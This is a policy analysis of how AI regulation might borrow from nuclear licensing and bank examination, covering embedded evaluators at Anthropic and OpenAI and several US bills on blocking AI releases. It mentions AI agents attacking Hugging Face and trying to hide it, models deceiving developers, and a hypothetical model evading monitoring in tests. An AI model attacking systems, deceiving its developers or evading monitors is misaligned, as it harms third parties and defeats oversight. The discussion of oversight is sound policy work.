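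One proposal, published in July 2026, ran to 553 pages (Patel, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, 2026). The agency issued eight proposed rules that July and August (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, *NIA Statement on Eight Nuclear Regulatory Commission Proposed Rules*). In October it finalised its first major change to reactor rules under the order, letting companies support an application with data from military and Energy Department demonstration reactors (Newsroom America, *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing*, 2026). Applicants must still identify any differences between the demonstration reactor and their own that could affect safety.

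In November the NRC narrowed the role of its independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which will now concentrate on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). The committee's chairman supported the change. The change is a sensible use of scarce experts as long as someone independent decides which technologies are novel. The Federal Aviation Administration largely left that judgement to Boeing when it certified the 737 MAX.

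Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* describes the executive order as directing the NRC to refocus on encouraging new nuclear power. That brings back some of the conflict that led Congress to abolish the Atomic Energy Commission. The NRC may well be able to license reactors faster without making them less safe, but its decisions to keep plants running will be harder to trust if it is also supposed to help the industry grow. CAISI could face a similar conflict, because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes American business.

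### How far the comparison with AI holds

Senator Lindsey Graham used nuclear licensing as a model for AI at the 2023 hearing. That same month, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI suggested in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency to inspect the most powerful AI systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The comparison is loose because the agency mainly checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, and it cannot close an unsafe power plant.

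The investor Marc Andreessen drew the opposite lesson in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which calls applying the precautionary principle against nuclear power perhaps the most catastrophic mistake of his lifetime and argues that slowing AI would lead to deaths. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made a more practical objection in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023). They argued that as training became cheaper, developers that no licensing system could control would be able to build powerful models, while licences would concentrate the market in a few companies.

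Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest where a licence is meant to prevent anyone from having a capability. A reactor stays in one place and needs fuel that governments can track, whereas a model is a set of files that a thief can copy, and a rival may train something similar a few months later. Suspending a licence could still stop a developer from running its newest models, which are usually the most capable and least understood. There are also far fewer frontier developers to license than nuclear sites.

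Speed is the bigger obstacle. NRC inspectors missed the corrosion at Davis-Besse even though the agency had known for about three decades that boric acid could corrode reactor parts. Many of the reactors operating in 2004 had been running since the 1970s, whereas inspectors at AI companies would have to recognise problems in systems that were only months old. Even the 18-month limit meant to speed up reactor licensing would be far too long for each new model, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than three months after GPT-6 Astra.

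A regulator could instead license the developer, station inspectors at the company and require approval only for major changes, much as the NRC amends a reactor's licence. This would suit frequent releases better and also cover models that a company uses only internally, but the regulator would have to define a major change.

The NRC's bulletin of August 2001 is probably the part of the nuclear system that would transfer most easily to AI. After cracks were found at one plant, the NRC required the operators of every similar reactor to report within 30 days on their own risk and inspection plans. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic searched its own records voluntarily. A regulator with the NRC's powers could have required every frontier developer to do the same search by the same date, without first deciding what makes a model safe enough to release.

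## Banking: examiners inside the institution

Government examiners work year-round inside the largest American banks. They can read a bank's records and question its staff, and their agencies can order it to change its business or stop growing. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators into their offices, and Anthropic compared its arrangement with bank examination. The evaluators got some of an examiner's closeness to the business but none of the legal powers. Those powers do not guarantee good supervision, as the failure of Silicon Valley Bank in 2023 showed.

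### How bank examination works

Three federal agencies examine banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury, supervises national banks, including most of the largest banks. The Federal Reserve supervises the holding companies that own banks, along with some state-chartered banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervises the rest. The law generally requires a full on-site examination every year, or every 18 months for smaller banks in good condition. At the biggest banks, resident teams examine one part of the business after another.

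Banks have to let examiners in. By statute, an OCC examiner can make "a thorough examination of all the affairs of the bank" and question its officers under oath. Corruptly obstructing an examination is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

Examiners rate a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on six subjects, including its capital, its management and its ability to pay depositors on demand. They also send the board written findings about specific problems, which the Federal Reserve calls "matters requiring attention" or, if they are urgent, "matters requiring immediate attention". The bank has to fix each problem, and examiners check that it has done so before closing the finding. Ratings and findings are confidential, and even the bank may not publish them, mainly because a public warning could cause depositors to withdraw their money all at once.

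If a bank does not fix the problems examiners find, its regulator can issue a formal order, which is normally public. The order can stop a practice, restrict the bank's growth or impose a fine, and the regulator can ban individual executives from banking. Banks can contest most orders but usually consent to them.

Examiners who spend years in one bank may start to see its problems as its managers do. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, led by the Columbia professor David Beim, found that the New York Fed's examiners deferred too much to the banks. The OCC rotates the heads of its large-bank teams, and senior examiners must wait a year after leaving government before they can work for a bank they examined.

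### Wells Fargo: two hearings and an asset cap

Wells Fargo set such high sales targets that thousands of its employees opened accounts customers had not asked for. The Los Angeles Times reported on the pressure in 2013, and the city attorney sued the bank in 2015. On 8 September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million to Los Angeles, the OCC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. It had fired about 5,300 employees, who may have opened about two million unauthorised accounts.

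The Senate Banking Committee questioned the chief executive, John Stumpf, on 20 September, and the House Financial Services Committee questioned him nine days later. Senator Elizabeth Warren told Stumpf to resign. Between the hearings, the board took back $41 million of his unvested shares. The bank also brought forward the end of its sales targets from January to 1 October. Stumpf retired on 12 October. He had shown no sign of leaving when the settlement was announced, so the committees deserve much of the credit.

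The hearings did not fix the bank's controls. Stumpf's successor, Tim Sloan, had worked at the bank for nearly 30 years. In 2017 the bank raised its estimate of possibly unauthorised accounts to 3.5 million and disclosed that it had charged hundreds of thousands of customers for car insurance they did not need.

On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve ordered Wells Fargo to keep its total assets at or below their level at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion, until it improved its governance and controls. The bank could still lend and take deposits, but to expand one business it had to shrink another. It had 60 days to submit plans for stronger board oversight and risk management, and an outside firm was to review the results by the end of September. The bank also agreed to replace four directors that year.

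The cap lasted seven years and four months. In 2020 the Federal Reserve made an exception for emergency pandemic loans to small businesses. It lifted the cap on 3 June 2025, after outside reviews and its own assessment found that Wells Fargo had met the conditions. It left other parts of the order in force. Between the end of 2017 and the end of 2024, JPMorgan Chase's assets grew from about $2.5 trillion to $4 trillion, while Wells Fargo's stayed at a little over $1.9 trillion.

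The committees twice got a faster result. Sloan resigned in March 2019, 16 days after testifying to the House, although the OCC had also publicly criticised the bank. But replacing the chief executive did not satisfy the Federal Reserve's order. The cap kept costing the bank money for each year its controls remained poor, long after the public had moved on to other scandals. Congress may have helped bring about the cap, since Warren had been pressing the Federal Reserve to remove the bank's directors.

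An AI regulator could use a similar order to freeze the amount of computing power a developer uses for training until the company fixes its monitoring. But computing power is a cruder measure of danger than assets are of a bank's size. A seven-year freeze would also probably put a frontier developer out of business, so the regulator would need to set conditions that a company could meet in months.

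The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) had dozens of examiners at Wells Fargo while employees were opening unauthorized accounts. The OCC's own 2017 review found that it had known of about 700 whistleblower complaints in early 2010 and had not followed them up properly. It later used its power over individuals, and in 2020 John Stumpf, the bank's former chief executive, accepted a lifetime ban from banking and a $17.5 million penalty. Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branches, pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination. Her case concerned a 2015 memo to the OCC that left out how many employees had lost their jobs over sales misconduct.

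### Silicon Valley Bank: 31 open findings

Silicon Valley Bank's parent company grew from $71 billion in assets in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021, mostly on deposits from technology start-ups. It put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and were preparing to withdraw another $100 billion when California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

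The Federal Reserve's review of its own supervision, which Vice Chair Michael Barr published seven weeks later, found that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. Examiners had issued six findings on its ability to meet withdrawals in November 2021 and three urgent ones on its governance and risk management in May 2022. In August 2022 they rated its governance deficient and began drafting an agreement that would commit the bank to fixing the problems. They had not finished it when the bank failed seven months later.

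Examiners were slower to deal with the bonds. The bank's model had shown that its exposure to interest rates exceeded its internal limit. In April 2022 managers changed the model's assumptions about how long deposits would stay, which eliminated the reported breach without reducing the risk. The examiners did not issue a finding on the modelling until that November.

The Federal Reserve could have restricted the bank's growth or ordered it to hold more cash. Barr's review attributed the delay partly to a habit of gathering more evidence and seeking consensus before acting. Staff said they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. Supervision had also lagged behind the bank's growth, and the Federal Reserve did not move the bank to its team for larger banks until 2021. The NRC's staff had shown the same reluctance to act over Davis-Besse.

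Barr favoured stricter regulation, and the review supported the reforms he wanted. But the Government Accountability Office and the Federal Reserve's inspector general also found that supervisors had been too slow to escalate. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, argued instead that examiners had spent too much effort on procedures and too little on the obvious financial danger. This criticism has some merit, because a list of 31 findings can hide the two or three that matter. In October 2025 the OCC and FDIC proposed limiting formal findings largely to practices that could cause material financial harm or that break the law.

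A 1991 law forces regulators to act when a bank's capital falls below set levels, but Silicon Valley Bank's reported capital never fell that low. The Government Accountability Office has urged Congress to consider adding other triggers, such as poor management. Lawmakers could set similar triggers for AI, for example by requiring a regulator to act if a developer left a serious finding unresolved for 90 days.

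Secrecy made the delay harder to notice. Depositors, investors and most of Congress learned of the findings only after the bank had failed. There is less reason to keep findings about AI companies secret, because publishing them would not set off a run by depositors, though some findings would reveal security flaws or trade secrets.

### METR's staff at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on every frontier developer to give outside evaluators continuing, "employee-like" access and cited bank supervisors as a precedent. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work on those terms. The company said it wanted to be publicly accountable but could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators could see the evidence and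 give the public their conclusions.

Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks and access similar to that of its own risk-assessment teams, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can require them to remove information in categories agreed in advance, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

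METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had started supplying information for it in August and had the right to remove anything non-public. The report states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

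*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw test scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers, but that Anthropic could decline individual requests. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a rate of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. METR warned that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement much more than was ideal. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the redacted details could help other developers go faster.

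The access still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In a public report in August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

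METR also disagreed publicly with Anthropic about a safety threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It would be illegal for a bank examiner to publish such a disagreement.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

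Sam Altman made a similar promise in September. Later that month, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, OpenAI published principles for outside assessors, which included time for the company to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

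Transluce, a non-profit research lab, has published the fullest terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of on-site work, starting in early December, to review how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Transluce's staff can use a few models, at least one of them internal, and read the models' unedited reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and decides any requests for more access, and Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce accepts no payment and says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

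Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction is serious because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such a model. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear complaints about access. The committee's members will therefore know more than the public or Congress, and they may press managers to act, but they are part of the organisation under review.

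Apollo Research has more time. Six of its staff will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its work. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes a further condition that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

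METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and choose its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz considers close to contract work.

These terms disappointed researchers who remembered Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for this work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen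 its relationships with the assessors.

### What the evaluators lack

| | Bank examiners | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of entry | Set by statute | By agreement with the company | By agreement, for set subjects |
| Who can end the access | Congress, by changing the law | Anthropic, since no law prevents it | OpenAI, and the Transluce and Apollo pilots also have fixed lengths |
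| Control over publication | The agency; findings are secret and formal orders usually public | METR publishes, and Anthropic can require redactions in agreed categories | Assessors publish, with redactions and some subjects excluded |
| Power to order a change | The agency can restrict growth, impose fines and ban executives | None | None |

The evaluators' one advantage over bank examiners is the right to publish, and they need it more than examiners would. If a bank doesn't respond to a finding, the examiner can ask the agency for an order, but if METR thinks a model is too dangerous to use, it can only tell the company and, within the redaction rules, the public.

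The difference in legal status also affects how honest a company has to be. Tolstedt was criminally convicted over a misleading memo because its readers included federal bank examiners. There is no equivalent offence of misleading METR or Transluce, although a company that did so might face a claim for breach of contract or for deceiving investors.

A congressional committee has some of the power to compel disclosure that outside evaluators lack. It could subpoena the unredacted version of METR's November assessment from either METR or Anthropic. But this might seriously weaken later evaluations, because companies would probably show evaluators less if they expected Congress to read everything.

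### The argument over voluntary access

The companies' best argument is that they can start now. No American law gives an outside evaluator a right to enter a frontier developer, and passing one and hiring inspectors would take time. Meanwhile, evaluators are learning which records matter, and their published terms let others compare the companies. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has fallen short of Altman's promise but welcomes the programme because the company created it voluntarily.

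The terms of access for outside evaluators have also improved during 2026. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies approved what non-public information could appear. Anthropic now limits that approval to agreed categories. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI let investigators in for six days to study one week of activity, whereas Apollo Research will have four months and can look at models still in training. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the problem that led to the breach, because it arose much earlier in development.

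The main objection is that a company can withdraw access it has granted. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges also doubts METR's independence because some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies and it shares a building with some of them, both of which METR has disclosed. An earlier post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, states that METR had not intended to claim it was providing meaningful oversight.

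Bank examiners also grow close to the people they examine, so legal authority would not solve every problem Gyges describes. But it would solve the most important one, which is that the company can end the examiner's access. Anthropic has little reason to remove METR while the findings are mild. It would be tempted to do so when a report threatened a major release or a share sale, which is when outsiders would most need to read it. Expelling METR would be embarrassing, which offers some protection, but a company could avoid the embarrassment by refusing more requests or letting a pilot expire.

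Gyges goes further and suspects that the comparison with banking is meant to evade real oversight. The evidence for that motive is thin, and Anthropic has said it will propose ways for governments to support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence. EconoTimes reports a target date of 15 December 2026 for the proposal. Bills in Congress would go beyond this by putting government evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic could answer much of the objection by recommending a legal right of access that the company could not revoke.

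## Bills that would give government power over AI releases

By early December 2026, members of Congress had proposed several bills that would let the federal government block the release of an AI model, but none had become law. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let a release go ahead unless the Commerce Department intervened. The Trump administration has already been reviewing models under a framework that it had still not published in October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls this a de facto licensing system. Congress is therefore partly deciding whether to give a legal basis to a power that officials already use informally.

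### Five bills compared

| Bill | Who is covered | Approval before release | Inspection | Power to stop a model, and penalties | State law | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | In the July version, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for larger companies | No | Licensed private verifiers | Commerce can block a dangerous model; the July version set fines of up to $10 million a day | Stronger state laws survive | Revised in November |
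| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Developers of advanced models | Yes | Independent verifiers | Commerce can refuse approval or block a dangerous model | Stronger state laws survive | Introduced 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Frontier developers | The government tests first, and the model must meet federal standards | Government evaluators inside the company | Commerce can block a release or order an emergency halt; civil penalties and liability to third parties | Stronger state laws survive | Discussion draft |
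| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | Developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | No, but the developer must take part in federal testing | The Energy Department can demand code, data and weights | No deployment by a developer that does not comply; at least $1 million a day | No override | In the Senate Commerce Committee since September 2025 |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | The largest developers | No | Incident reports and preserved records | Homeland Security can order a shutdown | None reported | Introduced in the House in summer 2026 |

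*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) rates the SAFE AI Act above FRONTIER and MONITOR. Under the SAFE AI Act, government employees would test models both before a company used them internally and before it released them. FRONTIER and MONITOR would leave the testing to private verification organisations.

The SAFE AI Act would also regulate development. CAISI could require a company to set and keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, or on the resources it puts into them. It could also require a minimum level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The bill would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Its main weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could order emergency halts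 almost immediately.

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced their bill a year before the others. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. The department would also have 360 days to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight. Under the text on congress.wiki, the department would consider options for controlling superintelligence, including "potential nationalization".

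Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote the AI Kill Switch Act after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The bill would let Homeland Security shut down a system it considered capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. It would also make developers keep forensic records, according to Lieu's office. Those records would help any later investigator. But a shutdown order is useful only if somebody notices the problem in time, and OpenAI was slow to notice the attack on Hugging Face.

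### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a federal AI law overriding state laws. Trahan agreed, and wrote that Anthropic's announcement of Mythos had persuaded her, according to the Institute for Law & AI. On 4 June they published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years it would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models, and it would have given CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026).

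DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked the draft's focus on catastrophic risk but said it offered too little to justify blocking state safeguards.

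On 23 July, two days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the Hugging Face breach, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the frontier-model part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The bill cut the draft's deadline for reporting a serious incident from 15 days to 72 hours and narrowed preemption to state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It also added a model's deception of its own developer to the list of reportable incidents, which the draft had left out, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* had pointed out. The most important addition would let the commerce secretary suspend a model.

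The sponsors also dropped the draft's useful protections for whistleblowers, and the bill created an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security without funding the office. On 25 June, the House Science Committee had approved a separate Obernolte bill that would write CAISI into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

Many safety groups came to support the FRONTIER Act. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he expected passing it to be hard. The praise comes from *What They're Saying*, a collection of supporters' statements from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, but several supporters also criticised the bill. AVERI, a research institute that works on AI auditing, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready.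 *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, wanted to add rules on containing models during tests.

Trahan's November revision would not preempt stronger state laws. That change won over the bill's critics, but the bill may have lost the support of Obernolte, its leading Republican, if preemption was his main reason for writing a bill. He has not formally joined the revision, though Trahan says they are still talking.

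### What Anthropic and Senate negotiators offered instead

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Evaluators would report such a risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The developer could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on their results.

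The FRONTIER Act uses the same thresholds for deaths and damage but covers more causes, including chemical and nuclear weapons and theft or extortion by a model acting without human oversight. It also requires verifiers to hold a federal licence, while evaluators under Anthropic's draft would only have to register. Under that draft, the government would have to convince a court before blocking a model. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates were angry and that Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that overrode state laws because its wording was "not precise enough".

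Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. That is plausible, since Commerce's June letter led Anthropic to shut off two models without Commerce going to court first. But the doubts about that letter's legality are a good reason to involve a judge. The July version of FRONTIER would also have made its own procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a model over catastrophic risk, so officials could not have improvised.

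In September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce a bipartisan safety bill within a week. Commerce Committee members were still negotiating the text that OpenAI supported. In October, the committee's top Democrat, Maria Cantwell, published a separate framework for catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. None of the serious frontier bills that Hashim and colleagues listed in December came from the committee's talks.

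### One release under two bills

Suppose a developer as large as OpenAI plans to release a model on 31 March 2028. In a test on 20 March, its staff tell the model to evade monitoring, and it often succeeds. The company still thinks the model is safe enough to release.

Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July, a frontier AI company would publish a safety framework before releasing a model, explaining how it decides whether to release a model or use it internally. It would also have an annual audit and a licensed verifier. Before the release, it would publish a report on the model, based largely on the company's own tests.

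The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would count deception that subverts a developer's controls as a "critical safety incident" only when it happens outside a test designed to produce it. OpenAI's most worrying results about GPT-6 Astra came largely from tests of that kind, and those test results would not count. The exclusion is sensible in one respect, because companies might run fewer difficult tests if each failure triggered a federal report.

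The verifier would assess the company's framework, governance, monitoring and fixes, but the release would not need its approval. If the verifier concluded on 25 March that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have to tell the government by 28 March. The commerce secretary could then make a written finding and suspend the model, but would not have to. A provisional order issued on the planned release date could last 45 days, until 15 May, and a final order could add another 90, until 13 August. The company would get an expedited hearing at which the government would have to prove its case, and the secretary would have to lift the order once the danger had passed. A longer suspension would require a new finding by the secretary.

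The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would replace the verifier with federal testers. The Energy Department could demand the model's code, training data and weights and run its own tests, some of them classified, and it would give the company a formal report. The bill sets no deadline for the testing. It also sets no special procedure for an appeal, so the company would have to take any dispute to an ordinary federal court.

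The bill also does not clearly let the department reject a model that tests badly. According to ObjectSecurity, the bill bans deployment unless the developer complies with the programme's obligations. A company that had handed over everything could therefore argue that it could release the model on 31 March, whatever the test results. The department might reply that taking part includes waiting for the tests to finish, and a court would probably have to decide. A company that withheld the weights would break the law by releasing the model. It would owe at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, which a company with billions in revenue could decide to pay.

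The SAFE AI Act would have been much stricter in this case. Federal evaluators working inside the company could have seen the result in March, and the commerce secretary could have blocked the release without waiting for an emergency.

### The arguments over release approval

Any required approval would delay some safe models for people who could benefit from them, including security staff who want to find flaws in their own software before attackers do. Congress could cap the review, perhaps at the 30 days in President Trump's voluntary order. But if developers could release a model when the time ran out, an overworked agency would in effect approve any model it had not finished reviewing. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised this problem about a framework in which CAISI would have to test each model but could not block it. It argued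 that such a requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up.

The staffing problem is real but manageable, because there are only about five frontier developers. The institute thought government testing at that scale could be faster and more independent than testing by a private industry that does not yet exist. The $100 million a year in the June draft would have been a reasonable start, and Congress could also charge developers fees, as it does nuclear plants. Giving a new regulator duties without money, as the July bill did, would leave it understaffed.

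Opponents of approval, including Sam Altman since 2025, also worry that it would help China compete with the United States. This concern is weaker for a law that covers only releases, because a developer could keep using a model to build the next one while waiting for approval. The July FRONTIER text would also cover a Chinese company that did business in the United States, though models with public weights would remain out of its reach. The concern is stronger for the SAFE AI Act's limits on growth in capabilities, which could slow American research itself. Supporters of those limits would need either an agreement with China or a convincing case that the research is too dangerous to continue at full speed.

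The hardest problem is measuring safety. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues that nobody can yet say how much testing is enough to show that a system is safe. It uses this to defend FRONTIER's private verifiers, arguing that a market for their work would draw money and talent into developing better tests. This is a fair argument for paying verifiers, but they would still not know how to judge models released before those tests exist.

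The July FRONTIER text tried to supply a standard, which was that a model's expected benefits should outweigh its catastrophic risk. Taken literally, this would allow the release of a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster if its expected benefits exceeded $100 million, the expected cost of that risk. The people exposed to the disaster might reasonably want a stricter rule. Estimates of such small probabilities would also be little better than guesses, and the verifier making them would be paid by the company it was assessing.

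Poor measurement is less of an obstacle when the government wants to stop a model after a clear failure, as when it grounds an aircraft. This favours the emergency powers in FRONTIER, SAFE AI and the Kill Switch Act, at least until better tests exist. The case for MONITOR is that some harms would be irreversible by the time an emergency order arrived.

Licensing could also favour large companies, which can more easily afford to comply. FRONTIER addresses this by reserving its heaviest duties for developers that, over three years, have taken in more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development, probably about five companies. But the regulator could only raise the bill's thresholds, not lower them. This includes the computing threshold for coverage, so some dangerous models could fall below it as training becomes more efficient.

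In the other form of capture, the largest companies come to influence the people checking them. FRONTIER would require verifiers to be independent of the industry and disclose their funding. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved proved too dangerous, unless it had warned about the problem and the developer had ignored it. This would give verifiers a reason to report problems. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called for a stronger rule, a law requiring every developer to accept independent monitors. SAFE AI's government evaluators would not depend on the companies they evaluate for income, though they might still hope to work for them later.

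### Whether federal law should override the states

Republicans who want a federal AI law have usually wanted it to replace state rules. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, complains of a chaotic patchwork of state rules. Some Democrats agree. In a statement published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Scott Peters of California backed the July FRONTIER Act partly to avoid "a fifty-state patchwork". Developers would rather prepare one incident report than several with different deadlines and definitions.

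Replacing state AI rules with uniform federal ones would save companies money, but it has been a bad trade whenever the federal rules on offer were weak or missing. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had called a ban of that length "too blunt". The July FRONTIER Act offered real federal duties in exchange for a ban on similar state rules, but it did not make the ban depend on those duties remaining in force. If a developer had persuaded a court that the reporting rules violated its right to free speech, the ban might still have stood.

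The newer bills set a federal minimum. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Rep. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". Celeste Maloy, the Utah Republican who co-wrote it, also wanted to let Utah set its own safeguards. Her support shows that not every Republican insists on preempting state law. Companies would still face different state rules under a federal minimum, but Congress could reduce the cost of complying by letting one federal report satisfy every state.

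### The rules already in force

California's S.B. 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. Frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model. They must also tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it threatens lives. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law does not give any official the power to approve or block a release.

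New York's RAISE Act is similar but takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed a frontier-model law.

These laws leave a gap for incidents like the one at Hugging Face. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, their definitions of a critical incident generally require actual harm, such as an injury, though they also cover some deception by a model. OpenAI's agents injured nobody, so OpenAI might have had to report them to California only because they tried to hide what they were doing, and only if the attempt showed a much greater risk of catastrophe. The July FRONTIER Act would have made any loss of control reportable. If the activity that one OpenAI team saw in late May had counted as a loss of control, the government could have learned of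 it more than a month before the attack.

The European Union has the strongest powers. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

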